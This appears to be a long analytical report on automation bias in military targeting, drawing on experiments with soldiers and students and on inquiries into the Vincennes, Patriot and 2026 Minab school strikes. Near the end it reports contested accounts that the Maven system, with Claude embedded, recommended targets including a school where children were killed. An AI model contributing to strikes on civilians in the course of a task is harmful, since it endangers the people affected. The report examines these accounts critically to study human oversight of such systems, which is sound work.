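A second experiment in Skitka's report involved 144 students, who worked alone or in 48 pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives, others learned that they must, and a third group learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

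Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced omission or commission errors. Teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People who were taught about it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions.

Working in pairs did not help either, which is a concern for any army that relies on a second signature. The second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve, which made the experiment a hard test of pairing. A second reviewer with no other work might catch more, but few headquarters can spare someone for that alone.

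The evidence on experience is mixed. Macnamara cites research in which people with more expertise relied less on decision aids. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a mammogram study in which wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the inexperienced seemed more likely to follow it. But Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Expertise may help people recognise a bad recommendation without making them look for events that the machine has failed to report.

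Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with almost 20,000 participants in total. They found that systems' explanations of themselves, which many designers have hoped would make supervision easier, often made the systems more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Some explanations may have strengthened misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Spending more effort on verification did reduce complacency. The review selected studies of over-reliance, so it cannot show how common that problem is compared with algorithm aversion.

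These findings support designs that make people do some of the work themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through tools that prompt users to reflect before accepting a recommendation. But friction takes time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time.

### What changes with language models

Most of the classic experiments used an aid that gave an alarm or a short directive, which a person could check against a gauge. A language model may produce a page of fluent text drawn from hundreds of documents, and checking it means reading those documents, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

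In a study by Jansen and colleagues, which Macnamara discusses, eight language models extracted data from thousands of scientific studies in less than an hour combined. The researchers estimated that a human coder would have needed more than 6,500 hours. However, the models were less accurate than people, and their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of information, so someone who wanted to use the results safely would have to know which kinds to check.

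Omissions are especially hard to see in a summary. Macnamara uses the term "illusion of exploratory breadth" for people's belief that they have considered all the evidence when they have seen only what an AI presented. An intelligence officer who checks every sentence of a summary against its source can still miss an omission error, such as the model leaving out a report that the building was a school.

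Macnamara thinks people may be especially prone to complacency with AI, partly because developers design many systems to imitate experts. She proposes to test this by randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without AI or to use it as an assistant, a second coder or a judge. The older results are a reasonable guide to the direction of the problem, but they will remain a poor guide to its size until researchers have run more experiments of this kind.

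She also questions whether personal responsibility is a reliable safeguard. Some research has found that people who feel more responsible for an outcome rely more on an algorithm. Among Skitka's students, however, those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. Keeping an officer formally responsible for a decision may be right for legal and moral reasons, but it does not necessarily make the officer check more carefully.

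### When relying on the machine is rational

Relying on automation can improve people's results, so it may seem unfair to call them biased for doing it. Skitka's students scored higher with the aid than without it, and checking every correct recommendation would waste a great deal of time. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. They do this because the flight computer sets the angle of climb better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

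The objection is sound as long as the aid is accurate enough, and Skitka's figures can be used to estimate roughly how accurate it must be. Students with the aid responded correctly to 94 per cent of the events it handled correctly, but to only 47 per cent of those it got wrong. Students without it scored 84 per cent overall. The aid was wrong on 12 per cent of events. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid's advantage would have disappeared at an error rate of between 22 and 23 per cent. At 30 per cent, students with the aid would have scored about 80 per cent, lower than those without it.

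This calculation weights all mistakes equally, and people might become more careful if they noticed the aid getting worse. But to notice, they would have to compare its output with other evidence, which people do less when they have an aid. A military system's error rate can change after an update, a move to another theatre or a new enemy deception. Each officer may reasonably rely on the system's good record and leave the checking to others. If they all do, nobody will find out that the record no longer applies.

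A carrier launch is much easier to monitor, because each one resembles the last and everyone on deck can see whether it worked. Pilots must still "closely monitor the catapult sequence", according to the flight manual that Kahn quotes. When the result of a decision is harder to see, as it often is after an air strike, the case for relying on the machine depends on separately checking a sample of its recommendations.

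### From students to soldiers

These experiments are strong evidence about cause and effect. Skitka's two groups faced the same events and differed mainly in whether they had the aid, so students' laziness or a dull task cannot easily explain the omission errors.

The numbers are harder to apply to military analysts. The 35 per cent catch rate comes from students who took part for course credit, after a short introduction, in a simulation where nobody could die. Professional analysts have more training and more at stake, and they might catch far more errors. But Skitka's students could check every directive against reliable gauges, and their aid erred on 12 of 100 events. An analyst may have only ambiguous images to check against, may face an error only once in a thousand recommendations, and may have a commander waiting for the list.

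Studies of pilots, radiologists and airport screeners suggest that experts are also prone to automation bias. Military training may help, since Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were less prone to it than comparable civilians.

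## What experiments and surveys of soldiers show

Experiments on military decisions conflict on whether people trust machines too much. In one, Israeli soldiers were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from a person. In another, most participants reversed a judgement about whom to kill when a robot randomly disagreed with them. The results conflict partly because the tasks differed and partly because the researchers differed in what they counted as too much or too little trust.

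### Following advice about an aircraft

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Participants practised five times with feedback and then completed ten timed rounds. In each round they gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

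Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, those who know a little to overrate it, and those who know a lot to rely on it appropriately. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to be overconfident. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and the results fit the expected pattern. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest scores.

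However, this curve measures reliance, not over-reliance, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people spotted more bad advice, or that they ignored more good advice. Among participants who had done badly when practising, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased, which is some evidence that they spotted more bad advice. But few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

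Many participants had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

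A regression in the same paper gives much higher rates, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, mainly because it includes only the trials with wrong advice. The lower rates are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. About half the trials had wrong advice, so excluding the rest roughly doubles both rates. For example, the cadets' 20 errors are 3.9 per cent of 516 trials but 7.8 per cent of 258. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which changes the result slightly. Its rates are more useful for estimating exposure because they measure how often people followed wrong advice.

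Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was wrong, and civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, both groups rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

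The likely reason is that the count treats some agreement as rejection. A participant "follows" advice only by changing an answer to match it, so someone whose first answer was already right has nothing to change. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but this doesn't seem to fit their numbers. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, so there were roughly 1,580 trials with AI advice of any kind, yet the analysis includes 1,592. If these include cases of agreement, the 45 per cent figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion.

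In some trials, the wrong advice may have matched a cadet's own wrong answer, so we also cannot subtract 8.3 from 100 and conclude that the cadets caught about 92 per cent of the wrong advice.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, but the cause is uncertain. They were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the regression adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of AI, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. That may be right, but without a group of civilians from 2025, nobody can separate the effect of military training from that of those three years. In Defense One's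 *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz himself calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment did not test omission errors, such as overlooking an aircraft that the software had failed to flag.

### Approving a strike that software proposes

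*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines how people who review targets for an army decide whether to approve or reject a strike. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts, according to the project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

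Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The experiment produced no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky thinks this should worry legal scholars who assume that people will approve AI targets without scrutiny, a claim he believes they have repeated so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

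Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap between AI and human intelligence. The size matters because a sample of 2,015 people can reveal a difference as small as a few percentage points, which would do little to protect anyone from a wrong recommendation.

It is also unclear whether the participants were mistaken, because the experiment compared approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence. Someone with good reason to think human analysts are more reliable should approve fewer of the AI's targets. This caution would be most valuable when a mistake would kill many civilians, and the participants showed the most caution in those cases.

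Soldiers who prefer intelligence from human analysts can still rely too much on AI. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the targets proposed by analysts and 70 per cent of those proposed by software, but only 60 per cent of each group are valid. They favour the analysts, but for every ten targets the software proposes, they approve at least one that is invalid. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be invalid and count how many of them the soldiers approved.

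The same problem affects the finding about explanations. The gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's summary of the article in a comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed three points of source data for each strike. The abstract reports less algorithm aversion and "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

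More approvals are an improvement only if the additional targets are valid. A useful explanation should make people approve more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are correct, and an explanation raises the approval rate from 60 to 80 per cent for correct and wrong recommendations alike. Soldiers then approve 72 correct targets instead of 54, but also eight wrong ones instead of six. The published summaries do not compare approval rates for correct and wrong recommendations, and the civilian studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed often found greater acceptance without greater accuracy.

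### Ignoring the machine and deferring to it

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested software that adds labels to video. Each of 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly soldiers and produced a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee chose whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and the rest had none. After 54 trainees had seen clear video, the researchers blurred it for the remaining 27 to make the labels more useful.

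The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. In one breakdown of the clear-video results, trainees decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. With blurred video, they did best with wrong labels, probably by chance.

The object the stranger held mattered far more, especially in clips that used an unusually shaped camera. The researchers' model estimates that, with clear video and wrong labels, trainees would make the correct decision about a person in military clothing 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he held the camera. About two-thirds would therefore shoot the person with the camera. Correct labels should have helped most in the camera clips, but the model estimates only their average effect across both objects, so it could have missed a benefit limited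 to the camera.

The trainees may still have been right to ignore the labels, because half the labels were wrong by design, which made them no better than chance. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many trainees reported losing trust in the software after its first mistake. This was sensible here, though it would look like algorithm aversion if the software were usually right.

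The sample was also small, so the study may have missed real effects. For one type of blurred clip, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with wrong labels and 70 per cent with no labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images one after another for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

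In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before they heard the robot and 53.8 per cent after it disagreed, little better than guessing. They retained some ability to recognise bad advice, since their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. Seeing the robot in person rather than on a screen made no difference.

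Holbrook and colleagues describe this as "a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI". Participants clearly became less accurate, but their behaviour was more reasonable than this description suggests. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right. If a participant believes that the robot is as accurate as she is, then when they disagree she should think both answers equally likely to be right, and expect that switching will not make her less accurate on average. Participants also tended to give way when they were unsure. Those who reversed an answer had started with an average confidence of 49 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who stood by theirs. They were wrong to believe that the robot's opinion contained information, but they had no way to find that out.

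### Advice from people and advice from machines

Holbrook's experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Studies that include both human and AI advisers have often found little difference. West Point cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials with an AI and 6.1 per cent of trials with a human analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant.

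*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants after much longer contact. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After they had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians.

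This advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person, nearly half of each group. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The results suggest that a familiar robot can influence a moral judgement about as much as a familiar person can, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. They do not show over-reliance, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its choice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

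The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study did respond to how well prepared the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Comparable civilians made almost no distinction between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

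Relying more on a system described as well tested is good judgement if the description is true. In the experiment, though, advice from the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more likely to be correct. The cadets had no way of knowing this, just as an officer who reads that a targeting system has passed rigorous tests usually cannot check the claim. Paying attention to evidence of testing protects officers better than ignoring it, but only if someone has tested the system properly.

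### What soldiers say about trust

Several surveys have asked cadets and officers about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in 2024, and by Lushenko alone in 2025, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. In Lushenko's research, officers' trust also varied with the level of command at which a system was used and the kind of human oversight it had, and some officers supported adopting systems they did not trust.

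That combination makes sense for an officer who expects the enemy to use AI and does not want to fall behind. Her answer to a question about trust would then be a poor predictor of whether she uses the system.

In the aircraft experiments, average trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.61 among West Point cadets and 0.59 among the civilians, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the regression, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict following wrong advice. Cadets were more likely than civilians to call AI exciting, but less likely to think it more accurate than people, so an army could conclude that its cadets trusted AI either more than civilians did or less, depending on which question it asked.

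Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more positive views of AI were more likely to follow its recommendations, so attitudes have some influence. But a questionnaire measures attitudes to AI in general, whereas a reviewer judges one recommendation with the evidence and time available.

People also judge poorly how much they rely on automation. After watching blurred clips with correct labels, the Australian trainees reported in 37.7 per cent of responses that the labels had affected their decision positively, and in 24.5 per cent that the labels had affected it negatively. The researchers could not detect a significant effect in the decisions themselves. Most trainees were also confident that they had decided correctly, even when they had not.

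### Why the results differ

The percentages from these experiments are not directly comparable. Holbrook's 58.3 per cent covers only cases in which the robot disagreed, while the rates in the aircraft survey also include rounds in which the adviser confirmed the first answer. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

| Experiment | Participants | When the advice came | How they could check it | Main result |
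|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | After a first answer | Against a guide | Cadets followed an estimated 8.3% of wrong AI advice, civilians 18.2% |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | With the proposed strike | From the information supplied | Fewer approvals for AI intelligence than for human intelligence |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | During the decision | By watching the video | No significant effect of labels |
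| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in the first experiment | After a first answer | Only from memory | 58.3% of answers reversed when the robot disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | After a first answer | No correct answer existed | 48.4% changed their choice |

The order of advice and judgement cannot by itself explain the difference between these results, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and still deferred to the machine more often than not. Answering first might still help people resist advice, since it gives them a judgement to compare with the machine's output. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a launcher before she has studied the picture has no judgement of her own to compare with it.

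Whether people can check the advice probably matters more. The Australian trainees could keep watching the stranger's hands and the cadets could compare an aircraft with the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Comparisons within individual experiments also suggest this. People in the aircraft survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and the Australian trainees reported more influence from the labels when the video was blurred. This would mean that soldiers resist software when they can check its advice themselves but otherwise defer to it. Armies buy these systems partly to handle data that no person could review, so soldiers may often be unable to check the advice in practice.

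High stakes seem to have made the Israeli participants more cautious about AI. Holbrook's team reminded participants that their errors could kill children, yet still found a great deal of deference to AI. However, their participants were less likely to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy. The same person can therefore be cautious about killing and still rely on a machine. This caution helps to stop the error if the software wrongly recommends a strike, but it protects less when the software wrongly clears a real threat.

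This explanation combines results from experiments with different participants, tasks and measures, so it remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require a single experiment in which soldiers received the same recommendations with and without a way to check them, at both low and high stakes.

The evidence so far suggests that soldiers do not automatically obey algorithms. Cadets rejected some wrong advice, Australian trainees largely ignored labels, and Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence. But these results are weaker evidence than they may seem that soldiers' scepticism will protect them from a system's errors. The Israeli summaries do not report how often personnel caught errors, and the labels given to the Australian trainees were wrong half the time.

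### The conditions of routine use

The high error rate is one of the largest differences between these experiments and a working headquarters. AI advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable. People would probably soon stop using a deployed system that erred so often. If a system errs once in a hundred recommendations, reviewers have far less reason to be suspicious, and the low-prevalence effect may make its errors harder to spot. The experiments could therefore overstate how often reviewers would catch the errors of a system that is usually right.

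Most of the experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20. Some Australian trainees complained that the clips were too slow to create any urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that real battlefield situations can last for hours and that fatigue impairs decisions. Tossell's cadets worked with their assistant for three months, but the researchers measured its influence with a single dilemma at the end. They did not track whether cadets checked the intelligence it provided less carefully in the third month than in the first.

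None of the experiments imposed a quota of targets or a commander impatient for the next list, and none tried to reproduce reviews lasting only seconds. Early reports described such reviews for Israel's Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect. If personnel over-trust an algorithm because they are following standing procedures, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation rather than to individual bias. Such errors add to exposure whatever their cause, and Kahn and colleagues suggest studying them with teams in a laboratory.

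The participants also had little to lose. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade for completing the survey, whatever answers they gave. An officer deciding on real targets may have to explain why a valid target she rejected escaped, or may kill a family by approving a wrong one. It is hard to predict which fear would influence her more, and it may depend on which mistake her commanders punish.

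The experiments also held the number of recommendations fixed. Shereshevsky regards growth in that number as a more profound risk than automation bias. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate, the system would produce about 18,000 targets a year. Even if reviewers distrusted the system enough to reject half of its targets, they would still approve about 90 times as many as the human-led process found.

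## What inquiries into accidents and near misses found

Accident investigators study decisions about real targets made by people who are frightened or in a hurry, which experiments cannot reproduce. Three American accidents and one near miss, spread over 38 years, show that software can contribute to a wrongful attack in different ways. It can classify a target wrongly or pass on an old mistake faster than before. In the earliest case, the software's data were accurate, but the crew misread them.

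### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civilian airfield. Seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the airliner, the captain decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people on board, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later study of the shootdown.

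The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's data tapes disagreed with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily, and it was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. A sailor in the ship's combat information centre kept reporting, eventually shouting, that it was descending towards them and gaining speed, although his own display would have shown it climbing.

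The ship's air-defence officer had the same figures on his console, but he passed the report to the captain without looking at them. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he "reacted to people" he had served with and thought reliable. This resembles automation bias, in that he accepted an answer without making a check that would have taken a few seconds, but the answer came from a colleague instead of a machine.

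The equipment made these mistakes easier. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so they had to look away to a separate read-out. A manual setting also contributed to the belief that the aircraft was a fighter. To identify an aircraft, an operator sends a radio query to its transponder, and a "range gate" limits the area from which the ship accepts replies. The gate did not follow a moving target automatically, and the operator had left it over Bandar Abbas. The ship then picked up a reply, possibly from an aircraft still on the ground there, in a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

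Kahn and colleagues go too far when they write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that decision. The crew relied too little on an accurate display, which can be as deadly as relying too much on an inaccurate one. Strictly speaking, this was not algorithm aversion, because the system had recommended nothing.

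A medical team that examined the crew's behaviour raised the idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is certain of what is happening rejects information that does not fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a much weaker source, gives a different explanation, in which the computer had assigned the airliner a new track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that really was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he received was accurate but described the jet. If that is right, the software did contribute to the error, and better stress training would not be enough to prevent another.

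Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the unidentified aircraft had taken off from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. Both judged the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. Both were assessing officers on their own side, which is a reason for some caution, but they were frank about the crew's errors.

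The Navy seems to have known more about the radar than about how crews used it. Crowe described the incident as one of the first experiences with Aegis in battle. Crist proposed a programme to test how stress affects crews on Aegis ships, and wanted simulated battles to include measures of human performance. This suggests that the Navy did not yet know how often a crew under extreme pressure would misreport an accurate display.

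### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and guides interceptor missiles towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and batteries could also defend themselves against radar-homing missiles. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* recounts that Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in March and April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy system and bombed its radar.

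According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the system had classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radar missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Both shootdowns were clear commission errors, because the software misidentified the aircraft and nobody stopped the launches.

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 account published by the Washington think tank CNAS and written by a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s. The Board found that crews in Iraq used it in a "largely automatic" way and that the Army had trained them to trust its software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to examine each track. But in 30 days of fighting, the crews faced only nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by their own side.

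The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls the friendly-fire rate, 18 per cent of engagements, unacceptable. Two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against Iraqi missiles. The error rate per friendly flight was about one in 20,500. The rate per observation was lower still, since many flights would have passed several batteries. The Board thought there could have been millions of such observations.

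Both rates are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged all of them while still shooting down two friendly aircraft. Friendly fire would have made up only 0.2 per cent of engagements, even though the software would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles. An operator whose trust was calibrated for a missile barrage would trust the system far too much when there were many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

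The armed forces already knew about one important weakness, the unreliability of Mode IV, the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The Board wrote that its very poor performance in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise", because it had also performed badly in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Its public summary does not mention any earlier measurement of a separate problem, how often the software would mistake an aircraft for a missile.

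According to the summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Poor communication probably contributed. Officers tended to assume that air-defence systems shared and matched their data, but the Board found they were far from doing so, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended repairing Mode IV, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the system.

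Giving operators more control would not necessarily make them safer. The crew of the Vincennes had full control and misread accurate data, and in 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. With more control, Patriot operators might have prevented both Patriot shootdowns, or they might have hesitated to fire at a real missile. The Army could investigate this by giving crews simulated days with a few missiles and thousands of friendly flights, and counting how often they fire at friendly aircraft and how often they fail to fire at a missile in time.

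### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

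The reported death tolls differ. Iranian officials initially reported at least 175 deaths. Shalev attributes a later count of 156 to the town's prosecutor. Yeung's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026) and Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also give 156, which in Yeung's account includes 120 children and 26 teachers. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Another UN communication, in July, cited information that at least 168 people had died, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

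#### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times examined images showing that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was visible on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as a military target when Central Command's officers used the data to create coordinates for the strike.

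An analyst had noticed the change to the building in 2019 and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

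The military had several chances to catch the error. Former military leaders explain in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that a fixed site like this would have been on a list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People would also have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images. The most thorough check therefore depended on a reviewer already suspecting a problem, which someone with only outdated information had little reason to do.

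Another check, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target but is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

#### Human error or over-reliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that they thought it was a common human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed people, specifically those who gather intelligence and study satellite images. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites it has already identified.

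Bloomberg later published a different account from people involved in the internal review, which EconoTimes summarises. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards site, and that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

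These accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat the officials' as an explanation of the error rate and that of Bloomberg's sources as an explanation of the catch rate. People created the wrong label and left it in an old database, so the officials may be right about where the mistake began. Reviewers may still have checked the target less carefully because it appeared on Maven's list.

David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. This is not evidence against over-reliance, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the software. Bloomberg also did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

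Anonymous sources still disagree about whether Maven recommended the school or only displayed a target that planners had already chosen. EconoTimes gives only a second-hand account of Bloomberg's findings. The officials quoted in March spoke early in the investigation, and people involved in a failed review may have reasons to blame either colleagues or software. Maven's logs might settle the question if they record how the site entered the list and what each reviewer opened before approving it.

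Accounts of the language model's role also conflict. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows what Claude did with the school, if anything.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the database listed the site as military, and Maven's recommendation correctly reproduced that entry. A test that compared Maven's output with the official records would therefore have marked the recommendation as correct. Testers would have found the mistake only by comparing the recommendation with independent evidence, such as recent satellite images.

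#### What officials knew, and what they have published

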